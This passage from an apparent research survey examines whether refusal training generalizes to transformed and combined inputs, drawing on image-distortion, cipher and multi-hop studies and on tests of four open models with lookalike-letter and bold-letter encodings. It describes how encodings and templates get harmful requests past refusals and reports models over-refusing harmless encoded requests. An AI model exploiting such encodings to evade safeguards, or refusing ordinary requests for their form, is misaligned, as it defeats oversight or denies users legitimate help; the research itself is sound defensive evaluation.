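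In the modular method, Mason and colleagues first trained a network on clean pictures and froze it. For each distortion, they inserted a module of extra layers and trained it to turn the activations of a distorted picture into those of the clean version. To classify a picture with several distortions, they applied the matching modules one after another.

All three methods had close to ceiling accuracy on single distortions. With ordinary or contrastive training, accuracy was far above chance on pairs and fairly good on sequences of three, but it fell with each added distortion and was rarely above chance at five or six. Contrastive training was only slightly better than ordinary training. The modular network had the highest average accuracy in every comparison except pairs of distortions on faces, where contrastive training was marginally better.

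Accuracy may fall as distortions are added partly because information is lost. Blur and impulse noise both destroy detail, and any sequence of five or six of these distortions includes at least one of the two. Mason and colleagues took their ceiling from a network trained and tested on clean pictures, so it doesn't show how much a perfect classifier could recover from a picture with six distortions. But lost information can't explain the whole shortfall, because inverting the colours and rotating the picture loses none, and neither ordinary nor contrastive training reached the ceiling on that pair or any other.

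The modular network's advantage is also hard to interpret, because Mason and colleagues gave only that network information about which distortions each test picture contained. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the modular structure.

The modular results also varied a great deal between runs. Mason and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and chose the most instructive one for their main results. With another seed, the modular network did much worse on faces, mainly because of where the modules were placed in the network. Mason and colleagues had chosen each position by its accuracy on a single distortion, but positions with about equal accuracy on that distortion could differ greatly on combinations. Validation on single distortions therefore could not identify which network would do well on combinations.

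Another modular version repaired the image instead of the activations. It chained networks that each removed one distortion, then passed the repaired image to a classifier. It did relatively poorly on two or three distortions, largely because the order of the repairs mattered, but it often beat every other method on longer sequences.

### Why invariance on single distortions did not predict success

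Mason and colleagues also measured how invariant the networks had become. For each neuron in the next-to-last layer, they found the category that activated it most and compared its activation for that category across distortions. One score measures invariance across clean pictures and single distortions:

I(single) = 1 − (highest activation − lowest activation)

The other compares a combination with whichever of those familiar forms is closest to it:

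I(combination) = 1 − (smallest difference between the combination and a familiar form)

In the paper's worked example, changed contrast and blur each barely lowered a neuron's activation on their own, but together they lowered it much further. The activation was 1.000 for clean pictures, 0.998 with changed contrast and 0.955 with blur, so the neuron's first score is 0.955. With both distortions the activation fell to 0.638, which gives a second score of 0.683.

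Across combinations, the second score correlated strongly with accuracy. The first score generally correlated with neither accuracy nor the second score, except with ordinary training on the small photographs. This fits the composition bound, in which invariance to single distortions covers only the first step.

The result is limited evidence against invariance training because the contrastive loss raised the invariance score only slightly. This may be because Mason and colleagues chose the loss's weight by accuracy on the training distortions, and a heavy weight reduces that accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that weak invariance training on single distortions brought little benefit on combinations, but it leaves the effect of much stronger training untested.

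A network can seem invariant because unwanted influences cancel out. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks in which an output should depend on only one input. A non-modular network may also compute a function of the irrelevant inputs that equals zero on the training data. Noise inside the network disrupts this cancellation and adds an error. With enough training data, networks trained with a penalty that favoured modular connections withstood such noise better. A second distortion could plausibly disrupt a cancellation in the same way.

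### Invariance learned on common classes reaches rare ones poorly

A network may also learn to ignore a distortion in some classes but not in others. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this on 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters. They made the class sizes very unequal, from 4,828 training pictures down to 5, and gave each picture a random rotation, background brightness or stroke thickness, depending on the experiment. They then measured how much the network's predicted probabilities changed when they transformed a new picture.

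Predictions were stable for large classes and grew less stable as classes got smaller. Training more often on pictures from small classes helped, but a large difference remained. Zhou and colleagues then gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only how many transformed versions each had. The pattern persisted, so it came mainly from the variety of transformations in each class.

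As a remedy, they trained a second network, without class labels, to imitate the transformations found in the whole dataset, and used it to make new versions of pictures from the small classes. Adding this to resampling raised accuracy, averaged equally over classes, from 42.2% to 50.0% for background brightness, from 39.5% to 49.2% for stroke thickness, and from 64.5% to 75.2% on German traffic signs. It did not help on a collection of 8,142 species, perhaps because the second network could not vary the pictures without blurring the differences between species.

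Refusal training has a similar imbalance. Harmful requests can be a small share of the training data, and some kinds of harm are much rarer than others. If a developer adds translated or enciphered copies of only the common requests, the model may not treat rare ones the same way. This is easier to fix for ciphers than for photographs, because the developer has the exact transformation and can apply it to every class of request.

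### Training on combinations directly

A developer can train on combinations if single distortions teach too little. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues did this in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022), using changes in hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, and tiny changes to individual pixels. They used a form of adversarial training, in which a search finds the strength of each change that causes the most errors and the network then trains on the altered pictures. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as they applied more changes to each picture.

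| Training | Clean | 1 change | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 33.4% | 25.8% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, pixel changes only | 53.8% | 27.8% | 23.9% | 12.7% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial, combinations | 60.0% | 51.0% | 48.2% | 44.5% | 42.2% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

As the number of changes rose from one to five, the network trained on combinations lost 12 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 30 for the ordinary network. The sharp fall at six changes came more from the type of change added than from the number, because the sixth was the pixel change, which is much more damaging than the others. Training against pixel changes alone made the network worse than the ordinary one on every other change. Geirhos and colleagues similarly found that training on one distortion could harm performance on another.

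Training on combinations lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 16 points compared with ordinary training. The order of the changes also mattered. On a set of small photographs, a network trained on combinations scored 30.0% against all six changes in random order and 18.8% when a search selected the order, so even with this training the network was much weaker against someone looking for its failures.

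Hsiung and colleagues trained and tested networks with the same six kinds of change. Their results therefore show how much training on combinations helps, but not whether a network can handle combinations absent from its training.

### How much of the space training has to cover

A middle option between training on single changes and training on every combination is to train on some combinations and hope that the network infers the rest. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied how many combinations the training data covered. It used pictures with two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, and left some pairings out of training. Colour and shape are properties of objects, not distortions, but the network faces the same problem of recognising familiar parts in a new combination.

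With few pairings in training, networks were nearly perfect on those pairings and often poor on the rest. Training on four times as many pictures of the same pairings hardly helped, and accuracy on new pairings was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. Accuracy on new pairings improved a great deal when training included a larger share of the possible pairings. It was no better than chance with under 10% of them in training, 60 to 80% with 25 to 75%, and above 90% on most of the datasets with more than 75%. These figures are optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues used accuracy on the new pairings to decide which version of each network to keep.

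They also proved that a network could need far fewer pairings. If it represents a red square as a "red" vector plus a "square" vector, and the vectors for different values are independent enough to tell apart, a classifier trained on two pairings for each value will be right on all the others. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, that is 20 of the 100 pairings. The networks trained from scratch developed this additive structure only after training on most of the pairings, which left few new ones it could help classify.

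Pretrained image models already have some of this additive structure. CLIP and DINO, two widely used models trained on very large image collections, did better on new pairings than networks trained from scratch, but they too improved as coverage grew. In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh argue that under standard training the additive structure is necessary, as well as helpful, for generalizing to new combinations. They found some of this structure in three families of pretrained models, and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

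The little other recent evidence on distortions is more encouraging than the results of Mason and colleagues. *SpaceDG* (2026) tests spatial reasoning on degraded pictures. On six realistic mixtures, such as haze in a long-range view, the base model averaged 37.0%, and training on degraded pictures improved its results. The mixtures were fairly gentle, since each combined one main degradation with milder versions of the others. Some test sets still avoid mixtures. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies one distortion at a time, on the grounds that mixtures may be more realistic but make it harder to tell which factor caused a failure.

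### Removing distortions one at a time

Cao, Cao and Meng (2024), in *Chain-of-Restoration*, noticed that image-repair networks trained to remove single distortions, such as rain, haze or noise, usually removed only one of them from a picture that had several. They therefore ran the network repeatedly. Before each pass, a small classifier determined whether any distortion remained and, if the network required that information, which one. The classifier was trained only on clean pictures and the distortions the repair network had been trained to remove. Unlike the modular network of Mason and colleagues, this system doesn't need a person to list the distortions.

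Cao and colleagues measured repair quality in decibels, where higher is better. On a test of four weather and lighting problems and their combinations, a network trained on images with one problem each scored 21.4. Repeated passes raised this to 27.9. That is close to the 28.7 scored by the same design trained on every combination, which took more than three times as long to train.

The method assumes that removing one distortion from a pair leaves a picture with a single familiar distortion. It fails when the removal changes the other distortion. For instance, brightening a dark, snowy picture also intensifies the snow, and the network hasn't learned to remove snow this intense. Removing the snow first gives a better result. Cao and colleagues regard this interference as unavoidable, though choosing a good order reduces it.

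### What carries over to text

A developer who chooses among refusal-trained models by their scores on single transformations could make the same mistake Mason and colleagues made with their modules, and pick one that fails on pairs. Testing some combinations during development would help, as long as the developer keeps others back for the final test. The work on coverage also suggests that a fixed number of training examples is more useful when it covers many different combinations than when it covers many requests in the same few forms.

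The evidence on invariance carries over less directly. Some training methods resemble the contrastive loss in that they push a language model's activations on an altered request towards those on the plain one. The image results are a reason to test these methods on held-out combinations. They are not a reason to expect the methods to fail, because the contrastive loss made the image networks only slightly more invariant.

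The steep fall in accuracy as more distortions are combined may not carry over to language models at all. Mason and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so most of what the networks learned about distortions came from the experiment. A language model has already been trained on many languages and ciphers in pretraining, and many text transformations lose no information, no matter how many are combined.

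A language model can also write out intermediate steps, while an image classifier has to answer in a single pass. Given "ubd", which is "cat" reversed and shifted by one letter, a model can reverse it to "dbu" and then shift it back to "cat". The intermediate text is exactly what a single shift would have produced, so the reversal hasn't made the shift harder to undo, unlike brightening, which makes snow in an image worse. A mistake in the first step would still make the second step wrong too, and longer sequences leave more room for mistakes.

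Refusal also requires a model to decline a harmful request that it has understood, which these experiments did not test. A classifier that recognizes a dog despite the noise will normally label it correctly, because naming the object is its only task, whereas a language model can decode a harmful request correctly and still answer it. High accuracy on distorted images is therefore closer to high decode ability than to a large harm gap.

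## How language models handle unseen combinations of operations

To refuse a transformed request because of what it asks for, a model has to recover the original request and then judge it. This takes two steps for a single transformation and more for several combined. Researchers have measured how well networks chain steps on harmless tasks, such as following toy commands, undoing ciphers and combining facts. These tasks have known right answers and give a model no reason to refuse, so failures reflect a lack of ability.

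### A toy language and the word "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command is paired with a sequence of actions drawn from six basic ones. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means two left turns, a jump and three walks. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the leading method for machine translation. They trained the networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

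The results depended heavily on which commands were held out for testing. With a random fifth held out, the best network got 99.8% of the new commands right, and training on only 4% of all commands still gave about 93%. When the training commands needed up to 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48, the best network on this test scored 20.8%. Giving that network the correct length of each answer raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

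In another test, the training set included "jump" only as a command on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. Accuracy was 90.3% in the same test with "turn left", apparently because commands such as "walk left" also involve a left turn, so the training set still included that action alongside others. When some combined "jump" commands were added to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

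A cipher that appears in refusal training only by itself is in much the same position as "jump". If pretraining included that cipher in combination with other changes, it may be closer to "turn left".

Even the successful networks made strange errors. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". A network that passes a test on a complex combination may therefore still fail on a simpler one.

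Other designs soon improved on these scores. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports substantially better results than other recurrent networks had achieved. Convolutional networks also did better, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that the SCAN test does not necessarily measure strong generalization.

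### Chaining functions with and without written steps

*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studies transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Its task resembles undoing ciphers. The input is a list of functions followed by the string to apply them to, which has six symbols, each one of ten possible symbols. Some functions are bijections, which replace each symbol with another according to a fixed table, as a letter shift does. Others are permutations, which rearrange the six symbols, as reversal does.

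In the main experiment, the list had five slots. Each slot held either one of four bijections reserved for it or an instruction to do nothing, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences. Ramesh and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on some of these sequences and tested it on all of them. The model wrote the string after each function in the step-by-step format and only the final string in the direct format.

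| Functions | Answer format | Sequences in training | New sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bijections | Step by step | 21, each with at most one active function | Failed |
| Five bijections | Step by step | 30–100 of 3,125 | Almost perfect |
| Five bijections | Direct | 2,000 of 3,125 | Failed |
| One bijection, one permutation | Direct | 250 of 625 | Succeeded |

When the model could write out its steps, training on about 3% of the sequences or less was enough for it to handle nearly all the others. But the training data had to include combinations of functions. Training on single functions failed even in the step-by-step format, probably because the model couldn't learn from those examples whether to apply each function to the original string or to the latest one it had written. These two rules give different answers only when a sequence has two or more functions that change the string.

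The order of functions in training mattered too. If any function may go in any slot, there are about 4 million possible sequences. Models handled functions outside their usual slots only if training included some sequences with this kind of reordering, and even with 100 such sequences they succeeded only partly. A refusal-trained model that has always seen translation before encoding might also fail when the encoding comes first.

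Ramesh and colleagues attribute the failure of direct answers to the fixed order in which a transformer's layers process the input. If an early layer applies function F and a later one applies G, the model can compute F followed by G, but to compute G followed by F it needs another copy of F in a layer after G. They prove that a transformer that can handle both orders exists, but training didn't produce one, perhaps because memorising the training sequences was easier.

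They suspect that combining a bijection with a permutation is easier because one changes which symbols appear and the other changes where they appear. The order of these two functions doesn't affect the result. For example, shifting each letter forward by one and reversing the word turns "cat" into "ubd" in either order. A model that answers directly may therefore find a shift with a reversal easier than hexadecimal encoding with a reversal, where order does matter.

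This was a small network trained only on symbol strings. A pretrained language model has already learned many operations and been trained on some combinations of them, so it may need fewer examples.

### Reading ciphers

Pretraining gives a model practice with some ciphers and almost none with others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences whose letters had been shifted by 1 to 25 places. Each prompt named the shift and included a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with each of the remaining shifts.

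The three cipher shifts GPT-4 could read, 1, 3 and 13, are the most common in web text. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, and explanations of ciphers tend to use a shift of 1 or 3. A person who could undo shifts of 1 and 3 could also undo a shift of 2, but GPT-4 couldn't, so it had evidently learned particular ciphers rather than the general procedure. Trouble with spelling can't explain this, because it spelled 99.9% of a test set of words correctly.

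Accuracy also depended on how probable the hidden sentence was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings of words. Its wrong answers could still be fluent. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A model that misreads a request in this way might decide whether to refuse based on something the user never asked.

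Writing out steps helped GPT-4 in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024), which tested it on single seven-letter words. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when asked for the answer at once, but averaged 32% when it worked through the word letter by letter. Small errors add up quickly in this task. If errors were independent, 85% accuracy on each letter would give 32% accuracy on a seven-letter word.

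GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. With letters, its accuracy generally fell as the shift required more counting, but rose sharply at the familiar shift of 13. Accuracy also ranged from 26% for the least probable words to 70% for the most probable. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the written steps involved real but error-prone reasoning, mixed with memorization and a preference for likely answers. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

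OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. On probable sentences, o1 did about as well with the rare shift of 12 as with the common shift of 13, but it used far more reasoning for the rare shift. On less probable sentences, it did worse with the rare shift.

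Training for reasoning made models much better at reading rare ciphers, but they still did better on familiar ones. These models are now old, and current ones probably read simple shifts much better. Familiarity may still matter for forms that are harder for current models, such as long combinations of operations and unusual wording.

### Combining facts without writing anything

A model that decodes a cipher, even in a single attempt, writes the plain text into its answer and can then use that text. Refusals usually come at the start of a reply, so unless the model reasons in writing first, it has to decide whether to refuse before it has written any plain text.

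Two-hop questions test this kind of silent chaining. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", the model must identify the spouse and then recall that person's birthplace. Researchers ask it to reply with only the city. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about couples and birthplaces. The training data included both the separate facts and the two-hop question for 450 couples, but only the separate facts for another 243.

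The models did well on two-hop questions about those 243 couples when they could write out the intermediate step, but otherwise did no better than chance, even though they had learned both facts. Balesni and colleagues tried to store the facts in the right order by training early layers on the spouses and later layers on the birthplaces, but this didn't help. They also trained the model to represent the spouse's name internally partway through its computation. This worked for couples in the training questions but not for new ones.

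Models did score above chance at silent reasoning when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when one fact came from pretraining. In the pretraining version, Llama 3 8B learned, for example, a fictional person's favourite programming language and then had to name the language's creator. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the pretraining facts. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with the roughly 64% expected if it had always combined the facts it recalled.

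Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is how the model represents the intermediate item. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but recalling Hay's birthplace requires "Hay" as a starting point, and a representation that works for one may not work for the other. Writing the name down solves this by turning the output into an input. The same mismatch could affect refusal if a model decodes a request well enough to write it out, but not in a form it can use to judge whether the request is harmful.

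Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether better pretraining data would help. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and added two-hop statements about some of them, such as the birthday of a person's friend. In the best condition, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people who had appeared in these statements but not in the later training on questions. For people who had never appeared in a two-hop statement, it correctly answered 1%, although it had learned 82% of the separate facts.

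Part of the 76% may be recall, because the pretraining data contained two-hop statements about the successful group. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations about particular people, not a reusable rule. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% for everyone, including the people covered by two-hop statements.

Somewhat larger models also struggled. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters and gave each a short prompt listing three people's birth years and linking other people to them. If the prompt said that Bob shared Ann's birth year, for example, the model had to supply Bob's year. No model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing among the three years. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt.

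Leading models have since become much better at this. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt built questions from real facts, choosing them so that guessing the most common answer would score under 5%. One type requires naming the element whose atomic number equals a certain person's age at death.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
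| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning and instead counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong. Progress was uneven, since Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini include a boost from meaningless text added to the prompt, which gave the models more computation before answering. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's two-hop accuracy from 46% to 60% and its three-hop accuracy from 18% to 34%.

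Models could chain more steps when they didn't have to recall facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a lookup table for every hop and repeated the problem and tables in the prompt. The model then answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and over 75% of four-hop questions. Undoing a cipher similarly requires only a small table of letters, but the model has to apply it to every letter of the message.

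### What scale and varied training can add

The improvement from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro raises the possibility that larger models and more data will eventually make combinations easy. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) argue for this in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, using controlled experiments. In each task, a plain network had to imitate a small network made by adding together a few components, or modules, from a fixed set. They trained the plain networks on some combinations of modules and tested them on others.

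Networks did better on new combinations when they were larger or trained on more combinations. The number of combinations needed in training grew more slowly than the number possible. With 16 modules in combinations of up to three, the networks' outputs explained 95 to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. This held for all six ways of specifying which modules to combine, including giving only examples of the result.

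Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network able to compute any combination of modules needs a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules available. Memorising every combination takes a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of modules in a combination, so the general solution becomes far simpler as tasks multiply. The proof establishes that such a general network exists, but whether training will find it remains an open question.

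Success also required training data that covered the modules well. Networks did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare in training, but not when a few were very common. They also did worse when some modules were never combined with the rest in training, because several different rules then fit the training data equally well but give different results for new combinations.

Refusal training could easily have both faults. A developer might include thousands of translated requests but only a handful in some cipher, or might combine ciphers with each other and translations with each other but never a cipher with a translation. Training on single transformations is the extreme case, because it includes no combinations. More examples of the same kind would not fix this. Similarly, Uselis and colleagues found that training image networks on more pictures of familiar pairings hardly helped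 them with new ones. Kernel theory also predicts that a model memorises less of each answer when training covers more pairings.

This evidence comes mostly from artificial tasks, where researchers know every module and can control how often it appears. *COGITAO* (2025) tested for the same effect of size in visual puzzles and found that models handled new combinations no noticeably better as they grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. That range is narrow, but the result shows that size alone doesn't always help. Greenblatt's comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training, because the models he tested differ in size, training data and training methods.

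### Three regimes for recognising harm

A model may be unable to decode a form, able to decode it only by writing out the steps, or able to use the decoded content without writing out the steps. This depends on both the model and the text. Without written steps, GPT-4 could not read text with a shift of 2, but it could read ordinary sentences with a shift of 13 about half the time.

Developers can use harmless text in the same composed form to test whether a model can decode it, and whether it can do so without writing out the steps. They could ask the model to decode one passage step by step, then give it similar passages and ask for a one-word answer to a question about their content, such as whether they mention an animal. The one-word limit matters because a model asked for the plain text can write down what it would otherwise have to work out silently.

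If a model cannot decode a form, it cannot judge requests in that form by their meaning or carry them out. The main dangers are that it will refuse requests needlessly, or misread them and still answer fluently. Adding such requests to refusal training has little value, because the model could only memorise them or react to their form.

A model that can decode a request only by writing out the steps presents a greater risk. It can work out a harmful request while answering, but it can't recognise the harm at the point where it would normally refuse. Training it to refuse composed requests immediately requires it to decode them without writing, which it can't do. In Ramesh and colleagues' direct format, which was similar, even training on 2,000 of the 3,125 combinations did not generalise to the rest. Safety training that uses reasoning can teach the model a better approach, which is to decode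 the request in writing and judge the result before it starts to answer.

A model that decodes a request silently can in principle refuse from its first word. But it must also judge the request, so a request with two transformations takes three steps. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% at two hops to 34% at three, and a model could similarly succeed at silently decoding two combined transformations but fail when it must also judge the request.

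That comparison may be too pessimistic, because recognising harm often takes only the gist of a request, while Greenblatt's questions required an exact answer. The one-word test is a closer match, since it also requires a judgement about decoded content. If a model passes this test but still has a small harm gap on the same form, the likely cause is its refusal training rather than its ability to read.

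## How released models treat harmful and harmless requests in transformed text

Measuring the harm gap on transformed text requires sending models harmless requests in the same form as the harmful ones, which researchers rarely do. Zhang and colleagues read 11 papers on transforming harmful requests to get past refusal. Only one also applied the transformations to harmless requests and reported the share wrongly flagged as unsafe, which reached 40% for one model. Two widely used tests of over-refusal contain no transformed text.

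### Four models and two encodings

Zhang and colleagues sent harmful and harmless requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Tülu-3-8B, small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that anyone can download. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set that pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same theme.

Each model received every request as plain text, as plain text inside a template, and as encoded text inside the same template. The template is a short introduction telling the model that the text is encoded. The main encoding replaces many letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, so a person sees almost no change, but the model receives quite different input. The table compares plain text without the template to encoded text with it.

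| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmless refused, plain | Harm gap, plain | Harmful refused, encoded | Harmless refused, encoded | Harm gap, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

In plain text, the four models refused between 38% and 95% of harmful requests, a range of 57 percentage points. Under the encoding, the range was only 8 points, so a test that sent only encoded harmful requests would make the models look almost equally safe. But their refusal rates for harmless requests differed by up to 69 points under the encoding, compared with 15 in plain text.

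In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the highest and lowest of four identical models typically differed by 4 points on the encoded harmful requests by chance, and by more than 7 points only one time in 20. The observed 8-point spread is therefore probably real, but it is too small to rank models by. Llama and Qwen, which differ by those 8 points, also differ by 0.61 in harm gap.

The harm gap clearly shrank in Llama, Tülu and Qwen. Mistral's drop of 0.09 could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.24. Mistral refused few harmful requests in plain text, but under the encoding it refused nearly all of them and 63% of the harmless ones. So a model can tend to refuse strange-looking text even if it doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests.

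Every model refused more than 90% of the harmful requests, but refusal depended little on whether a request was harmful, and in Llama it didn't depend on this at all. Wei and colleagues' 2023 diagnosis of mismatched generalization would suggest the opposite failure, in which harmful requests get through because safety training never covered their form.

A second encoding, which replaces ordinary letters with the bold letters used in mathematics, gave a different pattern. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of 18 percentage points. Qwen refused 86% of harmful and 9% of harmless requests, a gap of 77 points, which is close to its result in plain text. Tülu refused 44% of harmful and 6% of harmless requests. Mistral could not read this encoding and refused everything.

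Tülu's results show why both refusal rates matter. By harm gap, bold letters (0.38) and lookalike letters (0.42) did about equal damage in the same set of runs. But the model refused half of the harmless requests with lookalikes, while with bold letters it failed to refuse more than half of the harmful ones. The bold-letter result fits the 2023 diagnosis much better, although some of the requests the model didn't refuse may not have drawn harmful answers.

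The two examples conflict, so they don't support a general rule about encodings. A model's behavior depends on the specific combination of model and encoding, as Zhang and colleagues also conclude.

### How much of the loss comes from the template

Encoded requests usually come in a template that identifies the encoding, so comparing them with plain text mixes the effects of the encoding and the template. To separate these effects, one condition uses the same template with ordinary text. These harm gaps come from new runs, so some differ slightly from the earlier ones.

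| Model | Plain | Template only | Template and lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Llama lost most of its harm gap from the template alone, before any letters were changed. It refused 10% of the harmless requests in plain text, but 83% of the same requests when the template labelled them as encoded. Difficulty in reading cannot explain this increase, because the requests were still in ordinary letters. Tülu's loss also came mainly from the template, and the further loss from changing the letters was small enough to be chance. The template hardly affected Qwen's gap, but changing the letters reduced it by 0.25. In Mistral, the two effects ran in opposite directions and partly cancelled.

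A developer trying to repair Llama who saw only its collapse under the encoding might add encoded requests to its refusal training, even though the template's wording caused most of the collapse. Training on harmless requests inside the template might help more.

Zhang and colleagues tested the template alone and the template with the encoding, but not the encoding alone. Qwen's drop of 0.25 therefore measures the effect of lookalike letters inside the template, and their effect without it could be larger or smaller. The template-only condition also describes the text inaccurately, and a model might respond differently to that mismatch than to an accurate template.

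### Whether the models could read the text

To measure how well each model could decode the transformed requests, Zhang and colleagues asked it to write out the original text. The models recovered 88% to 98% of the harmful requests in lookalike letters. Llama, Qwen and Tülu recovered all of the harmful requests in bold letters, and Mistral recovered none. Mistral refused all 200 requests in bold letters because it could not read them. Without this check, those refusals would look like a complete failure of judgement.

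The team first measured decoding only on harmful requests, so it couldn't rule out that models refused more harmless requests because they read them less well. When the team measured both, the decoding rates differed by no more than 2 percentage points in 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding. In the exception, Tülu decoded 88% of harmful requests and 78% of harmless ones written in lookalike letters, a difference too small to explain its results.

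However, this test lets a model write out the text, so even a score of 98% doesn't show that the model can read the text silently before it starts to reply. Difficulty with silent reading may partly explain Qwen's loss, which came from the letters, but it cannot explain most of Llama's.

### What counted as a refusal

Zhang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to decide whether each reply was a refusal. They told it to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was unrelated to it. This instruction had a large effect because small models often respond to encoded text by copying it. When the team gave GPT-5 mini 1,500 pieces of encoded text with no replies, it classified every one as a refusal.

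To limit distortion from copied replies, each harm gap was recalculated without them, and the result was discarded if the gap moved by more than its margin of error. Of seven encodings, only lookalike letters and bold letters gave usable results on more than one model. Two others were unreadable to every model, and copied replies distorted the results for the remaining three in most models. For Llama with lookalike letters, leaving out the copied replies changed the gap by only 0.002.

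Two language models from other families then relabelled a sample of 200 replies. Using the same broad definition of refusal, they agreed with the judge at least 90% of the time in each group of replies. But one model described 49% of the judge's "refusals" as copying or irrelevance rather than declining, and the other described 63% that way. Excluding copies still leaves the irrelevant replies. The refusal rates are therefore better read as how often a model didn't engage with the request, rather than how often it explicitly declined. No person labelled any of the replies for this study.

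The team abandoned another common measure, the share of attacks that a judge marks as successful. Their judge marked 61% to 70% of replies to plain, harmless requests as successful attacks, because it was detecting any helpful answer. Published success rates based on a similar judge may be too high, especially if the transformed requests have drifted from their harmful meaning.

Zhang and colleagues list 12 faults in their methods, six of which made models look safer than they were. However, the main result may be too bleak, because the rule about copied replies tended to discard encodings under which models had kept a larger harm gap. The team also used the same 200 requests to choose the encodings and all the cut-offs and to report their results. Repeating a run changed the harm gap by 0.01 to 0.06, which is small compared with Llama's loss of 0.82 but not with Mistral's loss of 0.09.

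### Whether ordinary post-training closes the difference

Four models from different developers vary in too many ways to show what causes a loss of judgement. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers published a version from the end of each of its three training stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. Zhang and colleagues tested all three versions with lookalike letters.

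| | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful refused, plain | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Harmless refused, plain | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Harm gap, plain | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Harmful refused, encoded | 99% | 90% | 94% |
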